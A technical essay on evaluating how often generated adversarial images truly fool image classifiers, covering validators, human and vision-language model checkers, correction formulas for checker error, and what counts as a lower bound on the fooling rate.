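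A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It can choose from the same list as human judges, and here too the question shouldn't reveal the intended class or the classifier's answer. To test the class, the question should be "Which digit is this?" rather than "Is this a valid picture of a digit?", which tests only validity.

### Riccio and Tonella's comparison with people

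Riccio and Tonella tested DAIV and SelfOracle on images from five generators designed to make a classifier fail. DeepXplore changes the lighting of an image or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds noise to the pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal variables of a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and bends the lines. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN (house numbers cropped from photographs) and ImageNet, though DeepJanus could not be used on ImageNet.

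Each tool made 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet, for a total of 1,080 across all tools. Two of the study's 220 crowd workers judged each image. The table gives the share of images that passed each validator, the share that people found valid, and the share of the valid images that still showed the intended class. The human figures exclude images on which the two workers disagreed.

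| Dataset | Generator | Passed DAIV | Passed SelfOracle | Valid to people | Kept class, if valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
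| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

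Sinvad's house-number images are the clearest example of why a validator can't replace a check of the class. All 100 images passed both validators, and people judged 90% of them valid. But only 9% of the valid images still showed the intended digit, so about 8% of all the images were true misclassifications (0.90 × 0.09). Counting every misclassified image that passed a validator would give 100 successes, instead of the eight or so that people would confirm.

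Sinvad changes one element of the generative model's latent vector at a time by a random amount, guided by how close the classifier is to an error. This can produce an apparent error by turning the intended digit into a different one. In one published example, the intended digit was a 5, but people see a 1. If the classifier also answered "1", it was right. The validators had no basis for rejecting the image, because it looked like a normal house number. Sinvad's generative model was trained on the same kind of data as the validators, which helps explain why its images passed.

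On ImageNet, the validators passed every image from every tool, while people accepted only 60% of Sinvad's. Some of Sinvad's pictures were incoherent patchworks, but ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoders had learned to rebuild almost any combination of colours and textures. DAIV's threshold was also hard to set because the dataset it was supposed to reject consisted of celebrity faces, which share many low-level features with ImageNet's photographs.

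The validators also rejected valid images. MNIST digits have a black background, so slight noise in the background makes an image unusual without making it harder to read. The two workers agreed on 99 DLFuzz digits and judged all of them valid, but DAIV rejected 59. DeepJanus turned the house numbers into black-and-white drawings, and the validators rejected nearly all of them, although people recognised a number in 61%.

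### What 78% agreement means

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, averaged over both validators and all three datasets. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) cites this average as if it were the highest agreement the validators achieved. A program that accepts every image would have agreed with people 88% of the time, by the same method of averaging, because most of the images were valid.

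Both workers called 95 of the images invalid. Of these, the validator DAIV rejected 40 and the validator SelfOracle rejected 29. But 30 of DAIV's 40 and all of SelfOracle's 29 were DeepJanus house numbers, and the validators rejected almost all DeepJanus house numbers, valid or not. On MNIST and ImageNet, neither validator rejected any of the 25 invalid images.

The human figures are limited too, because the study used only one intended class per dataset (the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and pizza for ImageNet). Other classes could give very different results, as the digit 1 did in Song and colleagues' study. The ImageNet percentages are also imprecise, because there were only 20 images per tool. The two workers agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20, so its 60% is six images out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%.

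Leaving out the images on which workers disagreed removes the most ambiguous ones. For Sinvad's house numbers, 74 images remained, and about six of them were valid and still showed a 5. The share of true misclassifications among all 100 would be between about 6%, if none of the other 26 showed a 5, and about 32%, if all of them did. Even the higher figure is far below the validators' 100%.

In a follow-up, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, trained a validator on the human verdicts themselves. They enlarged the ImageNet part to 480 images and compared seven validators, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, two of OpenAI's vision-language models. These are some of the results for agreement with people:

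| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |

A validator that accepted every image would score about 96% on MNIST and 81% on SVHN, judging by the shares of valid images in the original study. Of the seven validators, only DeepNaqqal scored higher than this on either dataset. Sinvad's ImageNet images were again difficult. In a separate test on those images alone, DeepNaqqal agreed with people on 86.3%, GPT-5.1 on 68.3% and GPT-4o on 48.6%.

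The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a written definition of validity and asked for a yes or no answer, so these results don't show that it is bad at naming objects. People can also disagree about how distorted a digit can be before it stops being valid. All seven validators, including DeepNaqqal, test only validity, so none is designed to reject a clear 1 that should have been a 5.

### How well CLIP and vision-language models agree with people

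Recent studies have compared CLIP and vision-language models with people on more specific questions about generated images. The difference between CLIP and a vision-language model is largest in *EquiSteer* (2026), a study of fairness in image generation. Two people, GPT-4o and CLIP labelled 600 generated images for gender, eyeglasses and apparent race. On gender and eyeglasses, GPT-4o agreed with each person at least 97.8% of the time. On apparent race, which had five categories, GPT-4o agreed with one person about 95% of the time and with the other 83% to 86%, while CLIP agreed with people on only about 50% to 55% of the images.

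The two people agreed on apparent race for only 79% to 80% of the images, so the 95% figure depends partly on which person the researchers compared GPT-4o with. CLIP may also do better on ordinary objects such as broccoli than on faces. But the result is a good reason not to assume that CLIP, which costs less to run, will do as well as a vision-language model.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) tests image generators with detailed questions about their pictures. Its automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 pass-or-fail questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that required evidence from the image, it matched people 91.5% of the time when it grounded its answer in that evidence, but only 68.4% when it answered directly. Naming the main object in a clear picture is probably easier than most of these questions, but a judge may also need to examine a borderline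 picture of broccoli more closely.

Agreement can depend on which generator made the images. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.835 on pictures from Google's image generator but 0.584 on pictures from FLUX.2, a rival. Another judge, Qwen3-VL, scored 0.736 and 0.754 respectively. The judges were grading how well pictures met unusual prompts, not naming classes, but an evaluator who had measured Gemini's reliability on Google's pictures would have overestimated it on FLUX.2's.

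*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) comes closest to checking the images that fool a classifier. It altered images, questions or both until a vision-language model gave an answer that looked wrong, then used another model, Llama-4-Maverick, to judge whether the original answer was still correct. The judge first compared the altered input with the original without seeing the tested model's answer, then judged that answer in a separate request. This order keeps a wrong answer from influencing the judgment of what the picture shows.

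The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures that the main method produced. It classified another 14.8% as cases where the alteration had changed the correct answer, so the tested model's response might have been correct. Graduate students then checked samples of the judge's decisions. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task and the type of failure, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections.

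When an automatic checker disagrees with human labels, the labels may be wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o listed the ImageNet classes in about 3,000 difficult photographs and matched the existing human labels only 34% of the time. Annotators then reviewed the photographs, choosing among GPT-4o's answer and three other sets of labels without knowing the source of each. Measured against the corrected labels, GPT-4o's accuracy was 55%. Seeing the suggestions may have swayed the annotators somewhat, but many of the original labels were evidently wrong or incomplete. If a checker and a human panel disagree about an image, it is worth having new judges review the image before counting the disagreement as a checker error.

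### Checkers that share the classifier's mistakes

A checker that is accurate on ordinary photographs may do very badly on images chosen because they fool another classifier. If ResNet-50 mistakes a picture of broccoli for cauliflower because of an odd background, a similar classifier used as the checker may make the same mistake. It will then reject a real success, and the measured fooling rate will be too low.

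In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched for words, such as "foggy" and "wearing clothes", that make an image generator produce animals that a classifier gets wrong. Of 100 images made to fool a ResNet, the ResNet misclassified 97, and eleven other classifiers each misclassified between 86 and 92. Even if people could recognise the intended animal in all 100, an evaluator who used ViT, one of the eleven, as the checker would reject 91 of them and report at most nine successes instead of 97.

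Some of those images may not have shown the animal, in which case the classifiers were right to reject them. But fog and clothing are difficult for many classifiers, so shared mistakes probably explain most of the overlap. Checking the true class with a second classifier will most underestimate the success of attacks whose images fool many classifiers.

Vision-language models can share these mistakes too. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of four kinds of vehicle to fool one version of CLIP. They then asked other models to choose among police car, ambulance, taxi and school bus. The pictures fooled the targeted version 97.5% of the time and five other versions between 28% and 63% of the time. They fooled the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 22% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 35% of the time.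 These rates count only cases in which the model was right about a matching picture made without the attack. If the pictures still showed the right vehicle, a check by Qwen would have rejected about a third of the real successes, even with only four options. Both vision-language models are small by current standards, and a larger one might do better.

The checker should therefore share as little as possible with the classifier under test. Duan and colleagues chose their judge from a model family they weren't testing. They also filtered the images with a version of CLIP rather than SigLIP, a similar model, because some of the tested models contained a SigLIP component.

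Checkers of the same kind probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *GenOlympiad*, three vision-language models from Google and OpenAI agreed with one another on 96.7% to 97.6% of the questions. Gemini's verdicts differed from people's on 4.7%. If another model had the same error rate and its errors were independent of Gemini's, the two would disagree on about 9% of the questions, but the models disagreed on only about 3%. Some of the 4.7% may be mistakes by the people, however.

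### Checkers inside the optimisation

An attack can include the checker in its objective, so that it searches for an image that fools F but that the checker still classifies as broccoli. This can improve the images. Zhu and colleagues added CLIP similarity to the score that guided their choice of words. Ten volunteers rated how much of the intended animal the images contained, from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.1 with CLIP and 3.3 without.

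But such a search is also rewarded for finding the checker's mistakes. An image without broccoli that the checker wrongly labels as broccoli satisfies the objective just as well as a real success. If the same checker is then used to measure the fooling rate, every such mistake counts as a success.

Liu and colleagues measured how unreliable automatic checks can be in an experiment that tested the generator rather than a classifier. They searched for starting noise from which Stable Diffusion fails to draw the requested object, and used classifiers to decide whether the object was missing. The search could succeed either by removing the object or by making the classifiers miss it. With a standard gradient attack, the automatic success rate was 64.3%, but people confirmed only 12.5%, so most of the generator's apparent failures were classifier errors.

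Their own method did better, with an automatic rate of 100% and a human rate of 80.7%, so about a fifth of the reported successes were still false. It combined several classifiers, including one trained on outlines instead of full images. In a separate comparison with 40 repetitions, adding the outline classifier raised the share that people confirmed from 32.5% to 77.5%, so a more robust checker is much harder to exploit.

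How far a search can exploit a checker's errors depends on what the search can change. Zhu and colleagues' search only chose among ordinary words for things like weather and posture, so it had few ways to produce a picture that CLIP would mislabel. SD-NAE follows gradients and can move a word vector in any direction. If its objective included CLIP, I would trust CLIP's check of the results much less.

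A checker can influence the search without gradients. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026), a vision-language model suggests edits to a photograph, such as a new background or different weather. If the edited image fools the classifier, the same model checks whether the main object is still there and the edit looks plausible. If the model rejects the image, it writes a sentence explaining why, and the attack uses this feedback to suggest the next edits. The reported success rate on ResNet-50 is 94.1%.

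This is a sensible way to find good images, and the paper's filter is stricter than many. An attempt also counts as a failure if the edit names another ImageNet class and the classifier predicts that class, since the classifier may have correctly recognised something the edit added. But the model that checks the images also suggests the edits, and its feedback guides the search towards images it will accept. It also checks several images per photograph, which gives it more opportunities to accept a bad one. The paper doesn't report having people check the class, so we don't know what share of the 94.1% they would confirm.

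A search guided by an automatic checker can find images that fool the checker too, so it is better to score the results with a different one, ideally with human labels for a sample. Song and colleagues' 2018 attack used a classifier in its objective to preserve the intended digit, but people still judged that more than a tenth of the misclassified images did not show that digit.

### Comparing the image with an unattacked one

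Hu and colleagues object to using CLIP or a similar model as the oracle, because the evaluation can then only be trusted on images that don't fool that model. They propose that the attack produce both an adversarial picture and a similar one without the attack. Their relative success rate counts only pairs whose non-adversarial picture is classified correctly, so it is the same as the fooling rate over correct starts. To check that the attack hasn't changed the class, they measure how similar the two pictures are. They argue that a simple measure of visual similarity is harder to fool than a model that has to recognise the object.

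The drawback of checking similarity is that the adversarial image again inherits its label from the starting image, which works only for small changes. Hu and colleagues compare SD-NAE with their own method on MS-SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. When ResNet-50 guides the attack, SD-NAE's pairs average 0.433 and theirs average 0.961. They conclude that SD-NAE disturbs the content of the picture more. That may be true, but a gorilla turned to face the other way would also get a low score, even though its class hadn't changed. A high score is decent evidence that the class is unchanged, but a person has to check the images that score low.

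Image-quality scores don't measure whether a picture shows the intended class. In the same test, SD-NAE's pictures had the best average on CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to rate how good a picture looks. A sharp, attractive photograph of cauliflower would presumably also score well, even if the intended class was something else.

### Correcting the checker's pass rate

If an evaluator knows how often the checker errs in each direction, the pass rate can be corrected. Let p be the share of misclassified images that really show the intended class. The sensitivity, Se, is the share of these good images that the checker passes. The specificity, Sp, is the share of the bad images that it rejects. The share of all images that pass is then

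$$q=p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp),$$

where the first term is the good images that pass and the other is the bad images that slip through. Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Suppose that people have labelled 300 misclassified images. In 200 of them they see the intended class, and the checker passes 190, so Se is 0.95. In the other 100 they don't, and the checker rejects 90, so Sp is 0.90. If the checker passes 80% of all the misclassified images in the experiment, then

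$$p=\frac{0.80+0.90-1}{0.95+0.90-1}=\frac{0.70}{0.85}=0.824,$$

or 82.4%. The true share is higher than the pass rate because the checker wrongly rejects more good images than it wrongly accepts bad ones. If 100 of 200 runs end with a misclassified image, the last-step fooling rate under the strict check is therefore about 41.2%, not 40%.

An error in Se changes p more than an error in Sp when most of the images are good, and less when most are bad. In this example, if Se were 0.90, p would be 87.5%, a change of five points. If Sp were 0.85, p would be 81.3%, a change of only one point. For an attack like Sinvad on house numbers, where most of the images are bad, a pass rate of 15% gives a p of 5.9% if Sp is 0.90 and zero if Sp is 0.85. If the formula gives a negative number, Se or Sp doesn't fit the images, or the sample was too small.

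The formula also shows why no correction can recover p from the pass rate of a validator that accepts everything. Such a validator has an Se of 1 and an Sp of 0, so the denominator is zero. Its pass rate is 100% whatever the images show, so it contains no information about p. This happened with both validators on ImageNet and on Sinvad's house numbers.

Se and Sp have to be estimated from images like those in the experiment. In Zhu and colleagues' example, ViT would have had a sensitivity of at most 9% if all 100 images showed the right animal, and no test on ordinary photographs would have revealed this. The labelled sample should consist of images that the classifier under test got wrong, with the same generator, attack and classes as in the experiment. If the checker is much worse on one class than on the others, that class needs its own correction.

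The sample doesn't need the same mix of good and bad images as the experiment, so the evaluator can include extra bad ones to measure Sp more precisely. But choosing images by whether they passed the checker would distort both Se and Sp.

It is also possible to sample by the checker's verdict, using a different formula. If people find the intended class in a share *a* of the images that passed and a share *b* of those that the checker rejected, then

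$$p=q\,a+(1-q)\,b.$$

Figures from Duan and colleagues allow a rough calculation of this kind. Their judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures. People agreed with 88.8% to 93.9% of the confirmed ones, depending on the task, and disagreed with 5% to 15% of the rejections they checked. If those rejections are typical, the true share of real failures is between about 73% and 79%, slightly below the judge's 81.7%.

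Under an any-step rule, the evaluator has to calibrate the checker on whole runs, because its errors add up over a run, as human judges' errors do. If its specificity is 0.90 for single images and its errors are independent, it rejects all ten bad images in a run only 35% of the time. One way to calibrate it is to have people label every misclassified image in a random sample of runs. Se is then the share of truly successful runs that the checker counts as successes, and Sp is the share of failed runs that it counts as failures. If q is the share of runs that the checker counts as successes, the first formula gives the corrected any-step rate among runs with at least one misclassified image.

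## Computing the rate and saying what it is a lower bound of

The evaluator now has three classes for each image: the intended class y, the predicted class F(x) and the true class O(x). The fooling rate depends on which combinations of the three count as a success.

### Five outcomes for one image

| Outcome | People see | F answers | Label-only | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y | another class | yes | yes | yes |
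| B | another class | the class people see | yes | no | no |
| C | another class | a third class | yes | no | yes |
| D | another class | y | no | no | yes |
| E | nothing on the list | any class but y | yes | no | no |

An image also never counts if the classifier outputs y and the image shows either y or nothing on the list.

The jellyfish that ResNet-50 classified as a broom is an example of A. Collins and colleagues use "flipped class" for images in which the wrong class has completely replaced the intended one. These images belong in B if the classifier predicts the new class. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 that some classifiers still classified as a 3, which is an example of D.

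*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) also contains examples of a changed class, from a rerun of SD-NAE on ten classes, seven of them new. One SD-NAE image requested as a monarch butterfly showed a tiger. That image is B if ResNet-50 classified it as a tiger and C if ResNet-50 chose any third class. A request for a hamster produced a human, and a request for a fountain produced a forest. Both images probably belong in E, even though they are recognisable, because ImageNet's usual list has no class for an ordinary person or a forest.

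If each letter stands for the number of images with that outcome, then

$$\text{strict}=A,\qquad \text{label-only}=A+B+C+E,\qquad \text{loose}=A+C+D.$$

Every strict success is therefore also a label-only success and a loose success. The label-only and loose successes overlap, but neither set contains the other, because B and E count only as label-only successes and D counts only as a loose one. The label-only count exceeds the loose count by B + E − D. An image can meet both the label-only and loose rules without being a strict success, because it may be C.

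D should be rare in SD-NAE, whose loss pushes the classifier away from y, but it can dominate in other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). When they changed images by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the resulting images. A loose count would include the other 88% as errors, but a label-only count could include at most about 13%, because the proof rules out a changed answer on the rest.

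They also explain that D means little if nothing limits the change, because anyone could then take an ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 and present it as an altered 8.

Because of B, the label-only rate is a misleading guide to tuning an attack. Collins and colleagues' method has a setting for how strongly it steers an image towards a prompt that names both the true and the wrong class. As they raised it from 0 to 0.5, the average error rate of nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%. But at high settings some images had changed class completely and others showed both classes, so some of the added errors may be correct answers. Collins and colleagues looked at the images and chose 0.2, but someone using only the label-only rate would have chosen 0.5.

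### Images with more than one correct class

The table is based on the assumption that an image has at most one true class. Fazlija and colleagues make the same assumption about the original image in their definition, because an attacker could otherwise claim a success by changing the classifier's output from one valid label to another.

Optimisation may add a second object to an image that started with only one. Two of SD-NAE's published successes are a fountain that ResNet-50 labels "pedestal" and a microphone that it labels "spotlight". Fountains can stand on pedestals, and microphones often appear under stage lights. If the pedestal is visible, that label is at least partly right.

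The evaluator can allow for this by letting O(x) be the set of all listed classes that the image shows. The two criteria then become

$$\text{strict: } y\in O(x)\ \text{and}\ F(x)\notin O(x);\qquad \text{loose: } O(x)\neq\varnothing\ \text{and}\ F(x)\notin O(x).$$

Strict success still implies loose success. Judges would mark every class they see, and the evaluator would compare their answers with the classifier's afterwards.

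### Whether the label-only count could be enough

If nearly all misclassified images were A, the evaluator could skip the check of the true class. Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect mostly A. They consider a linear function with m inputs and n outputs, defined by a random matrix W whose entries are independent and no larger than K in absolute value. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change in the outputs satisfies

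$$\frac1n\max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|W\Delta x\|_1\le 4\varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\left(m\log 2+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}+\varepsilon Km.$$

The right-hand side is small when there are few inputs and many outputs. This is true of a generator, which turns a short random vector into many pixels, whereas a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator should be more stable than the classifier. If so, when the classifier's answer differs from the requested class, the error is more likely to be in the classifier than in the generator.

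They acknowledge that the argument needs strong assumptions, including that real networks behave roughly like these random linear functions. A lower upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual change is smaller. The average change per pixel is a poor guide to the class, as the altered 3 shows. In their human study, only about half of the misclassified images meant to show a 1 actually did. The argument may explain why the attack works at all, but it can't replace checking the images' true class.

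### Why Lin and colleagues call 43.5% a lower bound

Lin and colleagues require only loose success and a realistic look for an image to count as a natural adversarial example. They counted strict successes, so they describe their 43.5% (87 of 200 runs) as a lower bound on the actual fooling rate.

The inequality behind the claim is correct. If a run contains a strict success at some step, that same image is also a loose success, so

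$$\frac{87}{200}=R_{\text{strict}}\le R_{\text{loose}}$$

when both rates use the any-step rule on the same runs. The loose rate would be higher only if some of the other 113 runs contained a loose success.

Lin and colleagues don't report how many did. Since D should be rare, most of the additional runs would need an image with outcome C, where the picture now shows another class on the list and ResNet-50 has missed that class too. Such images were probably few, since most of the broccoli images still looked normal, but one is enough for a run to succeed. The loose rate may equal the strict rate or be several percentage points higher.

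The claim also treats the loose rate as the actual rate, which is questionable given the method's purpose. Lin and colleagues present SD-NAE as an improvement on searching through real photographs because it lets the experimenter control the examples, including their true class. Someone who wants a misclassified picture of broccoli has no use for a misclassified cauliflower. For that person, 43.5% is the actual rate, though it is a lower bound for a tester who will accept any recognisable picture that ResNet-50 gets wrong.

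Making a classifier give a chosen wrong class is much harder than making it give any wrong class. Haque and colleagues tried to make ResNet-50 give the class just before the intended one in ImageNet's numbering, while the picture still showed the intended class. SD-NAE succeeded in 0% of cases, and their extension of it succeeded in 7%. So 43.5% isn't a lower bound on the success rate of targeted attacks like these.

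### What the lower bound assumes

The bound requires correct judgments, but some mistakes do more harm than others. If a judge wrongly accepts an image with outcome C as broccoli, the run still contains a loose success. If the image is B or E, it may contain none. Suppose that w of the 87 runs contain no loose success at all, and that v of the 113 runs counted as failures do contain one. The true loose rate is

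$$\frac{87-w+v}{200}.$$

It is at least 43.5% only if v is at least as large as w. With w = 5 and v = 3, for example, it would be 42.5%. An image that shows both a fountain and a pedestal also adds to w if ResNet-50 classified it as a pedestal and the run has no better image.

The fooling rate is a lower bound only if the judges also required images to look natural. Lin and colleagues presumably required this for SD-NAE, but they were more lenient when they tested Song's method with a generative adversarial network. In that test they counted some images that, by their own account, did not look very natural, and the fooling rate was still only 14.0%. That rate is not a lower bound under their definition, because some of the counted images may fall outside it.

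The inequality holds for these 200 runs, with the same generator, classifier and number of steps. With new latents for the same ten classes, the strict rate could by chance be above or below 43.5%, and the loose rate could also fall below 43.5%.

### How often a classifier can be fooled

The result of an attack is also a lower bound in another sense, because a stronger attack might find errors that the tested one missed. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks therefore give an upper bound on a classifier's robustness.

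For generated images, let V_i be 1 if some allowed change to starting image i would give a strict success, and 0 otherwise. If the attack makes only allowed changes, each success it finds proves that V_i = 1, so

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i.$$

This inequality keeps the strict criterion and enlarges the search, whereas Lin and colleagues' claim keeps the images and relaxes the criterion.

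The right-hand side is usually impossible to compute exactly, but a proof can sometimes give an upper bound. For one of the defences in Song and colleagues' study, a proof shows that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can fool the classifier on more than 5.8% of the digits. If an attack within that limit fooled it on 4%, the true figure would lie between 4% and 5.8%. There is no such proof for SD-NAE's images, so the attack gives only a lower bound.

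The 113 failed runs therefore don't show that ResNet-50 is safe from those starting images. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. A gradient search is far more efficient than random trials, but when it finds no adversarial image, one may still exist.

We also need to define "allowed". If SD-NAE could change the latent freely as well as the word vector, it could replace any lion with any other lion that the generator can produce. One misclassified lion would then make V_i = 1 for all 20 lion starts. If the same were true of each class, the right-hand side would be 100%, and we would learn almost nothing from a lower bound of 43.5%.

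Haque and colleagues added a second stage that directly changed the pixels of SD-NAE's output. As they loosened the limit on these changes, the misclassification rate reached 100%, but the images also had more visible artefacts. They chose a tighter limit and reported 79%. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators of unlimited attacks to report the size of the change instead of a success rate. For SD-NAE, this could be how far the word vector moved before the first success, together with some measure of the visible change.

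### Rates that may be lower than 43.5%

The 43.5% rate is a lower bound only in some comparisons, and the table assumes that the judgments are correct.

| Compared with | 43.5% is |
|---|---|
| the loose or label-only any-step rate on the same runs | a lower bound |
| the strict any-step rate if the same runs continue for more steps | a lower bound |
| the strict last-step rate on the same runs | an upper bound |
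| the strict any-step rate after only 10 steps | an upper bound |
| the loose last-step rate on the same runs | neither |
| the strict any-step rate on other classes | neither |

The success rate under the last-step rule could be below 43.5% even with a looser label check, because some of the 87 successful runs may no longer have had an adversarial image at step 20.

The choice of classes could have raised or lowered the rate. Lin and colleagues started with 100 random classes and tested ten of them. If every class had the same number of runs, the average over all 100 could be as low as 4.35%, if the method never worked on the other 90, or as high as 94.35%, if it always worked on them. Both extremes are implausible, but we can't narrow the range from the published rate alone.

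### Six rates from one set of runs

In an invented example, an evaluator prepares 220 starting images, and the classifier already gets 20 of them wrong. The evaluator sets these aside and runs the attack on the other 200.

- In 130 runs, the classifier gives an answer other than y at some step. In 110, it does so at the last step.
- In 87 runs, at least one image is a strict success. In 60, the last image is.
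- In 12 more runs, there is a loose success at some step but never a strict one.

These counts give six different rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only, any step, wrong starts included | (20 + 130) / 220 | 68.2% |
| Label-only, any step | 130 / 200 | 65.0% |
| Label-only, last step | 110 / 200 | 55.0% |
| Loose, any step | (87 + 12) / 200 | 49.5% |
| Strict, any step | 87 / 200 | 43.5% |
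| Strict, last step | 60 / 200 | 30.0% |

The highest rate is more than twice the lowest for the same attack and images. The lower-bound claim concerns only the difference between 43.5% and 49.5%, which comes from the 12 runs with only a loose success. The exact loose last-step rate can't be calculated from these counts, but it is between 30% and 49.5%. It is at least 30% because the 60 runs with a strict success at the last step also have a loose one there.

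Of the 130 runs in which the classifier departed from y, 43 have no strict success. If these include all 12 loose-only runs, then in the other 31 the classifier was never wrong when it departed from y. It either named the new class correctly or classified something that wasn't on the list. If the 12 runs instead contain only images that changed class while the classifier still answered y, some or all of them could be among the 70 runs that a label-only count treats as failures.

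Including the 20 wrong starts raises the label-only rate by only 3.2 points here, but when an attack is weak, wrong starts can account for the whole rate. Collins and colleagues used an ordinary pixel attack to prepare images on ResNet-50 and tested them on ViT-H. The attack success rate was 10.5%, but ViT-H misclassified 10.9% of the untouched photographs.

With the 20 wrong starts included, the strict rate would be (20 + 87)/220, or 48.6%, if all of them showed the intended class. It would be 87/220, or 39.5%, if none did and none led to a success later.

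### Rates over fooled runs only

The same counts give another figure that is easy to mistake for a fooling rate. Among the 130 runs in which the classifier departed from y, 87 have a strict success:

$$\frac{87}{130}=66.9\%.$$

This is the share of apparently fooled runs that survive the human check. The strict rate over all runs is the product of this share and the label-only rate:

$$\frac{87}{200}=\frac{130}{200}\times\frac{87}{130}=0.65\times0.669=0.435.$$

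A method could have a survival share of 100% and still be nearly useless if it fooled the classifier in only two of 200 runs and both images were valid.

Song and colleagues' success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% against two classifiers have only misclassified images in the denominator, so they exclude failed attempts to fool the classifier. Their published algorithm starts from a random vector, optimises it for a fixed number of steps and tests the final image. If that image doesn't fool the classifier, the algorithm draws a new vector and repeats the process until it succeeds.

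If a share f of attempts fool the classifier, the strict rate per attempt would be 0.888 × f for the second classifier. That would be 88.8% if every attempt worked and 8.9% if one in ten did. Song and colleagues don't report the number of attempts, so their figure can't be compared with SD-NAE's 43.5%.

SD-NAE's figure can't be converted to Song's denominator either, because Lin and colleagues don't report how many runs had a misclassified image of any kind. That number must be between 87 and 200, so the survival share is between 43.5% and 100% and could be above or below Song's 88.8%. The step rules also differ. Song's algorithm tests only the final image, so the closest figure in the invented set is 60/110, or 54.5%.

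Song and colleagues' rates also have a different denominator from some of the other figures in their paper. They list their 85.2% success rate against one defended digit classifier beside 10.4% for the best published attack with small pixel changes. The 85.2% is a share of the images that had already fooled the classifier, while the 10.4% is a share of the digits attacked. They warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable, but for different reasons: the other attack accepted any wrong answer and could make only small changes.

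Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by running Song's method themselves with their own procedure and counting every run. The resulting 14.0% can be compared with 43.5%, unlike the published percentages. Because Lin and colleagues also used a different generator and harder images, the 14.0% doesn't show how much of the drop from Song's original figures comes from the change in denominator.

The denominator can be unclear even within one paper. Haque and colleagues report a strict rate of 44% for SD-NAE over 100 runs. They write that ResNet-50 classified every starting image correctly, but also report a 4% misclassification rate for 100 images without an attack. If four of the 100 runs started from misclassified images and were counted as successes, the rate over correct starts would be 40/96, or 41.7%.

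They also report that ResNet-50 was more than 90% confident in 33.33% of SD-NAE's misclassifications. This can't be a share of the 44 successes, because 14 of 44 is 31.8% and 15 of 44 is 34.1%. They add that such high confidence occurred mainly when the images were highly distorted and unrecognisable, so the figure probably includes images that would fail the strict check.

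## Comparing methods and stating the uncertainty

One method may have a higher fooling rate than another because of the method itself or because the two were tested differently. To attribute the difference to the method, an evaluator has to hold constant the classes, the starting images, the classifier, the number of steps and queries, the step rule and the strictness of the judges. Published rates can seldom be compared this way, even for attacks that make tiny changes to photographs and need no judges.

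### What has to match

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) compares 20 black-box attacks, which fool a classifier without access to its internal workings. It lists which of three conditions each paper's definition of success includes: the classifier gives a wrong class, the attack stays within a fixed number of queries, and the altered image stays within a fixed distance of the original. The 20 attacks use five combinations of these conditions.

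| Wrong class required | Query limit | Distance limit | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 9 |
| yes | no | no | 6 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 |

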